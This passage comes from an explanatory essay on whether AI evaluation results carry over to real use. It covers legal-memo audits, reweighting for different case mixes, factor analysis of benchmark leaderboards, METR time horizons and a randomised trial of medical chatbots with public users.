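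A critic might reply that "defect" was too coarse a label, and that the mismatch would have shown up under "outcome" if both studies had counted omissions and inventions separately. Reynolds agrees and counts this as a repair. But it works only if someone suspects that the distinction matters and the original report preserved it. Averages often lose such distinctions. Suppose testers add irrelevant text to 100 questions and the average score stays the same. Perhaps no answer changed, or 50 scores rose by 0.2 and the other 50 fell by 0.2. The model could also have got the same ten questions badly wrong both times.

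Results from Zhang and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, give some support to the second possibility. In 32 comparisons of models with and without irrelevant text, the median net change in the average score was 0.0068, while the median figure for how far scores on individual questions moved, in either direction, was 0.0678. Reporting only the net change would have hidden about nine tenths of the movement. The comparisons share questions and related models, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent cases, and other tests may give different results.

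### The employment-law example

Reynolds works through a complete audit for an imaginary group of employment lawyers in Ontario. They are considering a system that searches their legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer then reviews line by line. They would use it only to assess whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should have received (reasonable notice). Reynolds invented all the results, so they illustrate the method but don't show how any real product performs.

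The firm develops its prompts and scoring rules on old files, then tests the system on 200 later files of each type, taking one request from each client's file. Before the system drafts anything, two lawyers independently list the authorities that a correct memo must cite. The system answers every request twice. Before the second attempt, testers place similar but legally irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, so nobody sees both. A memo is defective if it contains a citation that cannot be traced, cites a passage that does not support the point being made, or omits a listed authority.

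The firm decides in advance to tolerate a defect rate of 3 per cent in the final memos. A use is "defeated" if any untraceable citation remains after review. Otherwise, it is "supported" if the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the defect rate is below 3 per cent, "defeated" if the lower limit is above 3 per cent, and "unresolved" in all other cases.

| Request and search conditions | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Confidence limit | Untraceable citations left | Result |
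|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

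The first result supports using this version of the system for termination clauses with this review procedure, but not dropping the review, using the system in another office or installing a later version. In the second result, only 1 per cent of the final memos are defective, but the test was too small to rule out a rate just above 3 per cent. The firm can test more requests with irrelevant cases added. It cannot combine these with ordinary requests to get a tighter limit, because the claim is only about requests with bad search results.

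Reasonable notice clearly fails, and the success on termination clauses cannot make up for it. Both topics are employment law, and the same system and review procedure produced both sets of memos. Yet review reduced the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 for termination clauses but only from 52 to 18 for reasonable notice. A firm that had measured the benefit of review on termination clauses and assumed the same benefit for reasonable notice would have badly overestimated it.

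The firm's rule is strict for a sample of 200 files, because it allows at most one defective memo. Even with a true defect rate of 1 per cent, well inside the tolerance, a use would pass only about 40 per cent of the time, and most of the failures would be "unresolved". To have a fairer chance of approving a good system, a firm would need more files or a higher tolerance. The confidence limits also treat the files as independent, although the same lawyers review many of them, and Reynolds says that a real study should allow for this.

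Even when a result is "supported", the firm still makes the decision and might prefer to use the system only for suggesting searches. The firm also chose the 3 per cent tolerance, which testing could not have determined.

### What the audit adds to Kane

One objection to the audit is that Kane's approach already covers it, because he requires support for every assumption in an argument, including those that connect one step to the next. Kane (2013) writes in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", which Reynolds quotes. Someone who followed Kane carefully would have noticed that neither study tested the system's searches.

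Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory has room for the principle, but replies that the remark about the weakest link assumes the links form a chain. This is a fair assumption when one organisation both designs a test and decides how to use the scores, as the college with the algebra test may do. But evidence about AI commonly comes from a developer, a university and a buyer who worked separately. Someone else combines it later, perhaps because all three wrote about "legal reasoning". Each study may then support its own claims well, while no one is responsible for the step from one study to another.

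This reply is a convincing defence of a checklist, but it doesn't make the audit a new theory of evidence. Nobody has yet established whether the checklist helps in practice. Reynolds suggests comparing evaluators who use it with evaluators who don't, to see which group finds more failures. He also admits that a firm could fill in every heading with poor evidence, or narrow a failing claim until it passes. Writing the claim down before the test makes it harder to narrow later. The headings can't guarantee that anyone thinks of the difference that will matter, since that takes knowledge of the field and of earlier failures.

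Few firms could afford to have lawyers prepare and score 400 files. A smaller firm could check some closed files, run the system alongside its ordinary work without using the output, and record any errors. Reynolds accepts this as long as the firm claims less, for instance by treating the rate of rare failures as unknown.

### Replacing a benchmark result or extending it

The employment lawyers' study provides no evidence that the vendor's benchmark was right. The lawyers tested one system, whose benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so the score cannot explain why some memos were defective and others were not. Their conclusion about termination clauses would be just as strong without the benchmark. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because direct evidence from the target setting replaces the inference from the benchmark. Vendors misread such a study when they cite it as proof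 that their benchmarks predict performance in practice.

To extend the benchmark result, researchers would need to run several systems on the same requests and check whether those with higher scores produce fewer defective memos. The sample size for this test is the number of systems. Three systems tested on 400 requests each would produce 1,200 memos but only three points on a graph of defects against scores. If the systems share a parent model, those points may provide less evidence than three independent systems would.

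A single firm rarely needs to do this. Replacement is usually the better choice, since the evidence comes from the firm's own files and the firm need not settle whether the model is "good at legal reasoning" in general. But the next firm has to start from nothing, and so does the same firm when it wants to use the system for a new kind of request. A tested link between scores and defects would help all these firms choose which systems to try. Benchmark and local results can also agree without either serving as a premise for the other. Reynolds calls this convergence, and it adds support only to a claim that both results are actually about.

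### Reweighting for a different mix of cases

Sometimes the new setting differs from the old one only in how common each kind of case is, and the new result can then be calculated from the old one. Suppose a general hospital tests a system for writing discharge letters and finds serious errors in 2 per cent of routine letters and 10 per cent of complex ones. Nine in ten of its letters are routine, so its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. At a specialist hospital, only half of the letters are routine. If the system performs as before on each kind of letter, the error rate there will be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 per cent. The overall rate more than doubles solely because a larger share of the letters are complex.

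Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat this calculation as the simplest case of what they call transportability. They want to know when researchers may apply a causal effect that they learned from an experiment in one population to another population, which they can observe but not experiment on. In their example, researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. The formula is

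P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and z is an age group. The notation do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who takes it. P denotes probabilities in Los Angeles, and P* denotes those in New York. The researchers take the probability of the outcome in each age group from the trial, weight it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results. In the hospital example, z is the kind of letter, and P*(z) is the share of each kind at the specialist hospital.

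The calculation is right only if the effect in each group is the same in both places. For the hospitals, the system must also fail on 10 per cent of the specialist hospital's complex letters. The rate may differ, because "complex" could mean several medicines at one hospital and an organ transplant at the other. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar case from software that makes predictions about its users. If the records of users' recent activity are out of date, reweighting by other attributes corrects for a change in who the users are, but not for a change in how active otherwise similar users have been.

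Even choosing the groups takes knowledge that the figures don't provide. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers have no record of age, use language skills (which vary with age) instead, and find that skills differ between the cities. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire the skills younger, the Los Angeles result holds in New York without adjustment, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong. If the skills differ because the ages do, the unadjusted result may be wrong. The recorded data can look identical in both cases. The hospitals would face the same problem if they used the length of a patient's notes as a sign of complexity, because longer notes at the second hospital could mean either that its patients are more complex or that its doctors write more.

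Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over to another population depends on causes and cannot be settled by statistics alone. They propose drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a square marker wherever the mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a point unmarked means assuming that the mechanism there is the same in both. If researchers mark every point, nothing carries over and they have to start afresh in the new population. The diagram makes researchers state their assumptions, which they often avoid doing. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that an author who lists threats to a result looks prudent, while one who states an explicit assumption invites criticism.

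Scores do not fall by a standard amount when an AI system is applied to a new population. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tested AI agents on medical research tasks, some of which used patients from a different population. In one task, each agent's score on the new population was between 85 and 99 per cent of its score without the change. In a task on sepsis at a new hospital, the range was 41 to 63 per cent. A buyer who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the drop in the second task.

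Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise when the target has many cases of a kind that was rare in the source. Suppose the general hospital tested 500 letters, of which 50 were complex. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for its own rate of 2.8 per cent, but about 2.1 points for the reweighted estimate of 6 per cent for the specialist hospital, because half of the weight falls on those 50 letters. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) also describes reweighting as a correction for bias that reduces precision. In its test on the mathematics and reading scores of students in Wallonia, Belgium, the reweighted predictions had slightly larger errors than the unweighted ones. Reweighting is therefore worthwhile only when the difference between the populations affects the result enough to outweigh the loss of precision.

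A buyer can do none of this with a single overall score. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark makers publish scores weighted for a few typical uses. For MMLU, a widely used test covering many academic subjects, this would require the score for each subject and an estimate of how often each subject comes up in use. The separate scores should stay visible next to the weighted one. If nine in ten of the employment lawyers' requests concerned termination clauses, their overall defect rate under ordinary search would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.35 per cent. That is below the 3 per cent tolerance, but clients with a question about reasonable notice would still receive a defective memo 9 per cent of the time.

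Reweighting cannot help with kinds of cases that the source never sampled. Suppose that a third hospital has 70 per cent routine letters, 10 per cent complex letters and 20 per cent letters about children, and that nobody has tested the system on children's letters. The first two kinds contribute 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.4 percentage points to the error rate. The children's letters contribute 0.2 times an unknown error rate, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.4 to 22.4 per cent. Testing more adults' letters would make the 2.4 more precise but would not narrow this 20-point range. To narrow it, the hospital has to test some children's letters or find evidence that the system's errors on adults' letters predict its errors on children's.

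## Do scores in one domain predict scores in another?

A hospital that has tested a system only on adults' letters could estimate its error rate on children's letters if systems that do well on one kind usually do well on the other. Checking this requires test results from many systems on both kinds. A single hospital is unlikely to have such data, but public leaderboards list the scores of hundreds of models on a dozen or more benchmarks. On these leaderboards, a model that scores well in one subject usually scores well in the others. A buyer can use this pattern to draw up a shortlist, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a system will fail.

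### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining why many scores rise and fall together. It goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying quantity, general intelligence, explained the pattern.

To apply the method to AI, the analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculates how closely each pair of columns is correlated. The next step is to look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce these correlations. With one factor and scores on a common scale, the formula is

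score = loading × factor + remainder

Each model has one value of the factor, and each benchmark has one loading, which measures how strongly it depends on the factor. The remainder covers luck and anything specific to the benchmark. If a legal test has a loading of 0.9, a medical test has a loading of 0.8 and they share nothing else, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If several legal tests correlate more strongly with one another than their loadings imply, the analyst can add a second factor for them. A factor on which every test has a high loading is called a general factor.

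If there is a general factor, the law firm could use scores on almost any test to help predict scores on legal tests. If there is also a strong separate factor for law, the firm needs legal scores. But a factor only summarises correlations, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that a single ability causes it. Models could also have similar scores across subjects because they learned from much the same text, or because newer models are better than older ones at everything.

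### One general factor, and a little more

Zhu analysed a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which gives every model the same tests under the same conditions. The data, from 6 July 2026, cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The main results use the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. GDPval consists of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of tasks the model does by typing commands into a computer. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, the model deals with a simulated customer and must follow a company's rules. The other eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

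Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. If success at paid work depended on an ability that academic tests miss, the correlations between economic and academic benchmarks should have been clearly weaker than those among the economic benchmarks.

Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real table with tables of random numbers of the same size, to decide how many factors the data support. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The strongest dimension accounted for 9.53 of the twelve units, or 79 per cent. The second accounted for 0.91, which the second dimension in random tables often exceeds, and the threshold for keeping it was 1.57. Zhu therefore kept one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate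 one.

A second test gave a different impression. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, testing only on models that had not been used to fit the prediction. The average of a model's other scores explained 77.1 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8 per cent. Using three factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. The gain is small, but the interval excludes zero.

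The two results are compatible because the tests set different standards. The strongest dimension leaves only 2.47 units of variance for the other eleven, and a second dimension would need nearly two thirds of that to reach 1.57. A weaker dimension can still improve a prediction. Suppose that hard-working pupils get better marks in every subject, and that some pupils are also slightly better at languages than at science. The difference may be too small to count as a second factor in a table of a hundred pupils, but giving extra weight to a pupil's German mark will still help a little in predicting their French mark.

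The gain doesn't show that paid work requires a special ability, because three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. Three factors predicted better than the average did with two methods that add up weighted scores, but worse with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu gives more weight to the results from the weighted-score methods because they were more accurate overall.

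When predicting one economic benchmark, Zhu included the other three among the predictors. A law firm that has only academic scores for a new model would want to know how well those scores alone predict professional work. Testing this requires hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, which nobody has yet done with these data.

Zhu also extracted three factors, regardless of the rule, to see how the benchmarks group. All four economic benchmarks had their highest loading on the same factor, as did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific programming. The factor may therefore reflect long tasks with many steps and tools more than paid work itself. If so, the law firm may learn more about a research assistant from another multi-step task than from a written law examination. This evidence is tentative, because a test of broad knowledge also loaded on the factor and the estimates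 were imprecise.

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. Zhu cites one that found three among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. A different statistical rule would have kept four factors in the July 2026 data. The number of abilities the models seem to have depends partly on which models, tests and rule the analyst chooses. In nearly all the studies, the first factor is by far the largest.

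### The effect of release date and size

Release date could make scores in different subjects correlate across a leaderboard. If every new model is better than the last at both law and chemistry, scores in the two subjects will correlate strongly, even if law scores don't help predict which of two models released in the same month is better at chemistry. Similarly, among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more lessons. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation would almost disappear.

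Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's first factor (R² = 0.505). To remove its effect, Zhu calculated the typical score on each benchmark for each model's release date, and analysed how far the model scored above or below it. In the three-factor analysis, this reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The fall was larger, at 24.1 points, when the data included only one row for each underlying model.

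Release date matters because newer models really are better. Controlling for release date answers a narrower question, but it is the one most buyers have. The law firm wants to compare three or four current models, and a correlation calculated over several years of progress probably exaggerates how well one score distinguishes them. Zhu therefore advises such buyers to compare models from the same release period.

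An earlier study, Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size instead. It used leaderboard scores for openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, ranging from 0.11 for two unlike tasks to 0.93 for two that both involved recalling details from a list. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, a common measure of size, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Some of the agreement between tasks therefore came from larger models doing better across the tasks, but much of it remained among models of similar size.

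In the same thesis, the largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance in a simple model, but only 41 per cent in one that adjusted for size. The second model also put the scores on a different scale, and a version with the new scale but no adjustment for size gave 41 per cent too. The change of scale therefore explains the fall, although Kearns presents it as the removal of a factor that stood in for size.

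The general factor may also have weakened as developers began to build models that reason at length before they answer. Krakauer found that a single dimension explained 92 per cent of the variance in four benchmarks for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for the next six months, and 64 per cent from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In human mental tests, the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

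The last of these periods had only four models, so Krakauer treats the fall as unconfirmed. The fall could also be a ceiling effect. When most models get nearly full marks on a test, the remaining differences are largely luck, which does not correlate across tests. Zhu's later data, which include harder tests and many reasoning models, still have one dominant dimension.

### Law, medicine and mathematics within one test

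Leaderboards usually give one score for a whole benchmark, which hides differences between subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 subjects within MMLU, using the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between models' raw scores was 0.916, and the lowest was 0.489.

Raw scores treat every question alike, although some distinguish good models from bad ones much better than others. Xie and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the test-taker's ability and the properties of the questions together. In their version, the probability of a correct answer is

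P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + d))

Here θ is the model's ability in the subject, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 0, ability makes no difference to the answer. The method estimates an ability for each subject and a general ability that lies as close as possible to all of them. The table gives the rank correlation between subject ability and general ability for some of the subjects.

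| Subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Professional medicine | 0.988 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.962 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.901 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Machine learning | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

A ranking of models by general ability would thus be almost identical to one by professional law or medicine, but quite different from one by college mathematics. Professional fields are not necessarily the ones whose rankings differ from the overall ranking. Within this test, a buyer would have lost little by using the overall ranking to choose a model for legal questions, but could have chosen badly for mathematics.

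The figures near 1 partly reflect the method, which pulls each subject's estimate towards the general one so that estimates from short tests can draw on results from other subjects. The models are also much alike, since about 98 per cent are variants users made from a fairly small set of published models. Half of those with a known size have around seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Leading models may differ from one another in other ways.

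A more important limit for the law firm is that all the questions have the same format, with five worked examples and four answers to choose from. Answering the "professional law" questions in this table has more in common with answering multiple-choice questions about nutrition than with searching a database for a judgment. Desai and colleagues found that tests agree more when they share a format, which is a reason to expect such high correlations. The result supports transfer between multiple-choice tests of law and medicine, but not from a law test to legal work.

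The method also identified 2,589 questions, about a fifth of the total, on which higher general ability did not help. Models answered only 17.1 per cent of them correctly on average, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, and models with higher general ability did slightly worse. Some of these questions may have a wrong answer key or misleading wording. The 2,589 questions were especially common in a few subjects, including professional law and virology, so a model's raw score in law may depend partly on questions that don't measure its ability.

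### From programming to mathematics, but not back

Evidence can transfer better from one domain to another than in the reverse direction, even though the correlation between their scores is the same both ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, found one such case.

The researchers were addressing a different problem, which was how to compare leading models that all get full marks on a benchmark. Scores no longer distinguish these models, but the transcripts of how they solved the tasks might. The researchers took tasks in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity that the best earlier models had all solved. They showed an AI judge two correct solutions to the same task and asked which came from the more capable model. They used many such verdicts to predict how well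 each new model would do on harder tasks that the judge had not seen, and measured its actual ability on those tasks with item response theory.

This worked fairly well within a single domain. The researchers then used verdicts from one domain to predict ability in another. They could do this only because they had earlier models with known abilities in the second domain, which they used to work out how to interpret the verdicts there. The table gives the average squared errors for sixteen models from late 2025 and early 2026. The last row shows the error from assuming that every new model has the average ability of the earlier ones.

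| Evidence used | Error in predicting programming | Error in predicting cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from the same domain | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Cybersecurity or programming transcripts, whichever is the other domain | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Science transcripts | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics transcripts | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| No transcripts | 2.14 | 1.39 |

Mathematics transcripts predicted programming ability with 18 times the error of programming transcripts. Neither mathematics nor science transcripts predicted it significantly better than using no transcripts. But programming and cybersecurity transcripts predicted mathematics and science ability about as well as those subjects' own transcripts did. Their errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, compared with 0.42 when mathematics transcripts predicted mathematics ability and 0.21 when science transcripts predicted science ability.

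One plausible explanation is that the programming and cybersecurity tasks required more skills than mathematics. The models worked on them as agents, taking a series of actions with tools and reacting to the results. This takes reasoning, as mathematics does, but also planning and noticing when a command has failed. A judge has little chance to see those skills in a correct solution to an easy mathematics problem. In cybersecurity, removing the tool use from the transcripts raised the prediction error from 0.20 to 0.79. But removing it made no difference in programming, so the explanation cannot be complete.

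The asymmetry could also come from the judge, which was already less reliable in mathematics and science. It sometimes judged solutions by how they looked. In one physics example, it preferred the solution with an explicit proof and missed a false statement in it. The programming and cybersecurity tasks differed from the others in both subject and form, and the study's results don't show which difference mattered. Separating the two would require agent tasks in mathematics or plain questions about programming.

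The result comes from an AI judge's reading of transcripts from a small number of models, and benchmark scores might not follow the same pattern. It is still a reason for buyers to ask which skills the source task leaves out. The engineering office could reasonably take success at a long design task as evidence that a system can do the calculations involved, but success at isolated calculations is weaker evidence that it can complete a design.

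Scores in one domain can also stop predicting scores in another when a new kind of model appears. In early 2025, judges that had learned from older models badly underestimated the mathematical ability of five early reasoning models. Their average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind. Hiding the models' long reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, but it was still far too large. A buyer who has found that one test predicts another for last year's models therefore needs to check whether it also does so for a few current ones.

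### What a correlation says about failure rates

If two tests have a linear correlation of 0.79, one explains 0.79² = 0.624 of the variance in the other, which leaves about 38 per cent unexplained. (Zhu's average of 0.79 is a rank correlation, to which this calculation does not strictly apply, so it only illustrates what a figure of that size means.) If scores on the second test typically vary by 10 points around their average, knowing the first score reduces the typical prediction error to about 6 points, because √0.376 = 0.61. The actual score would then be within 12 points of the prediction about 95 per cent of the time. For the law firm, a 12-point error could be the difference between a useful system and one that creates extra work.

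Several scores together predict performance in another domain better than a single score does. In Zhu's data, the average of the other eleven benchmarks explained about 77 per cent of the variance in economic scores. But this predicts how a model compares with other models on the same test, and it requires existing test results from many of those models.

A correlation between scores in two domains does not show how high the scores are in either. Suppose that three systems score 80, 85 and 90 per cent on an examination. At one law firm, 3, 2 and 1 per cent of their memos, respectively, are defective. At another firm, with harder cases, 60, 50 and 40 per cent are defective. The examination ranks the systems correctly for both firms, but although the best system may be good enough for the first firm, the second should probably buy none of them.

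Real scores can also keep models in nearly the same order while their levels differ. Zhu reports that removing suspect benchmarks from a price index for AI models hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. In the MMLU data, the models ranked in nearly the same order in most subjects, but they were right more than half the time on every marketing question and less than half the time on most high school mathematics questions.

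Some benchmarks report only how models compare with each other. On the leaderboard that Zhu studied, GDPval scores are Elo ratings. Judges compare two models' work on the same professional task, and a model gains points when they prefer its work. A high rating means that judges usually prefer the model's work to its rivals', but it does not show whether an engineering calculation they preferred was safe to use.

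Rare failures are even harder to predict, because a 500-question test could not reliably distinguish a system that makes a dangerous dosing error in one letter out of 1,000 from one that does so in one out of 10,000. Two systems could therefore have the same score on every benchmark in these studies and still differ tenfold in how often they make the error the hospital most wants to avoid.

### How much levels differ between domains

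In July 2025, the research organisation METR compared AI capability levels across domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, using a measure called the 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The comparison drew on nine existing benchmarks and, for self-driving, on data about Tesla cars.

The best models at the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that involved using a computer through its screen or a web browser. A model that could handle a 100-minute programming task might manage only one to two and a half minutes of clicking through ordinary software. Horizons in both groups were rising at similar rates, so a study of trends would have found close agreement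 between them even though the models were far less useful for computer use. In self-driving, horizons doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software and reasoning.

These lengths are now out of date. By May 2026, METR estimated one model's horizon on METR's software tasks at 16 hours or more. The 2025 estimates were also rough, since many of the benchmarks had no measurements of how long the tasks took people, and METR warned readers to treat any single result as noisy. The benchmarks did not test the main skills of management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR expected horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

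Small differences in reliability could produce large differences in horizon. If every step of a task must succeed and failures are independent, a model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). At 93.3 per cent, it has an even chance of completing only ten. A drop of less than six percentage points therefore makes the horizon about seven times shorter. One unfamiliar tool may be enough to cause such a drop. In one benchmark of screen-based tasks, inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75 per cent of the failures examined.

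The scoring rule can have an equally large effect. Suppose a legal memo has to meet 20 requirements and the system meets each one 90 per cent of the time. The system will score 90 per cent on a test that gives partial credit. On a test that accepts only memos that meet all 20, it will score about 12 per cent if the failures are independent (0.9²⁰), and somewhat more if they tend to occur in the same memos. With independent failures, raising the success rate on each requirement to 98 per cent would raise the strict score to 67 per cent.

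A system can score very low on a strict test of professional work and high on an ordinary benchmark, and the low score doesn't mean that its output is nearly worthless. Which score is more useful depends on the workflow. Partial credit better reflects the system's value if a lawyer will check a memo against every requirement and can easily fix any that fail, while the strict score better reflects it if the memo goes straight to a client.

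### Accuracy on the line

A model's score in one setting sometimes predicts its score in another. Machine-learning researchers speak of "accuracy on the line" when models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data fall close to a line on a graph. Models that do better on the familiar data then do better on the unfamiliar data, and the line also gives each model's expected accuracy there.

Suppose that a group of hospitals tests several systems on both examination questions and discharge letters, and finds that

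letters without a serious error = 1.5 × examination score − 55

with both figures in per cent. A system that scores 80 on the examination should then write 65 per cent of its letters without a serious error, and one that scores 90 should reach 80 per cent. The hospitals can use the line to estimate the result for a new system before testing it on letters. But they could not have found the 1.5 and the 55 without testing other systems on letters first, and the line may not hold for a new kind of model, as the judges' failure with the first reasoning models suggests.

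A line relating scores in two settings can fit perfectly and still not hold in a third. Suppose model A recognises collapsed lungs by their chest drains, as the radiology model did, and model B recognises them by the appearance of the lungs. Because most patients with a collapsed lung in the test images already have a drain, A scores 92 per cent and B 88. At a second hospital with similar patients, A scores 90 and B 86, and more models of both kinds would probably continue the pattern. The ranking reverses among patients whom nobody has treated yet, where A falls to 60 per cent and B to 80. A buyer who saw only the scores from the first two settings might conclude that A is better everywhere, because the drains were just as helpful at the second hospital as in the original test.

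Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark for testing whether models cope with new conditions can expose reliance on a misleading cue only if the cue stops working in the new data. The models that rely on the cue most should then lose their advantage, so accuracy on the new data should not rise steadily with accuracy on the original data. Salaudeen and colleagues found a strong positive relation between the two accuracies in most of the popular benchmarks, and they conclude that these benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting such reliance.

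A close fit is therefore reassuring for a buyer whose cases resemble the new data, but it is not evidence that the models have learned the right thing. The hospital would learn more from testing on a small set of X-rays without drains than on X-rays from a third hospital whose patients have already been treated. To choose that set, someone must first suspect that the models rely on the drains, which usually takes a person who knows how doctors treat a collapsed lung.

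## What do medical test scores show about care?

Medicine has unusually direct evidence on transfer. Researchers have scored AI models on examination questions, invented cases and doctors' real queries, and have observed patients and doctors using them. A model can do very well in one of these settings and poorly in another.

### A model alone and a model with a user

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial to test whether this helps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.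 The participants, 1,298 UK adults, imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

Three groups each had to consult a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

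| | Model alone: names a relevant condition | Model alone: right course of action | With a participant: model mentions a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better or worse than the control group at choosing a course of action, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If model users named one in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47 per cent.

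The table shows that the first loss of information occurred during the conversations. The models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69 per cent of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important details, though in seven of those the participant supplied more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

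The second loss was larger, because participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when it had come up in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

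Across models and scenarios, the models' benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with the scores of the people using them. The benchmark consisted of 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60 per cent, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while the people using it scored below 20 per cent.

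Using a second language model to play the patient did not work much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real participants, and how often they did so in each scenario was unrelated to how often the participants did. They were also too consistent, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, whereas people varied. This matters to buyers because simulated users are a cheap and increasingly common way to test a chatbot.

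The trial is good evidence that a model's score does not carry over to a workflow that includes an untrained user. It is much weaker evidence about today's products, because it collected its data between August and October 2024 and all three models are now long out of date. A newer model may well ask for the missing symptoms, which would reduce the first loss. It is harder to guess whether people would also act on its correct suggestions. Participants also received £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with real symptoms might try harder or panic.

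### Cases with information missing

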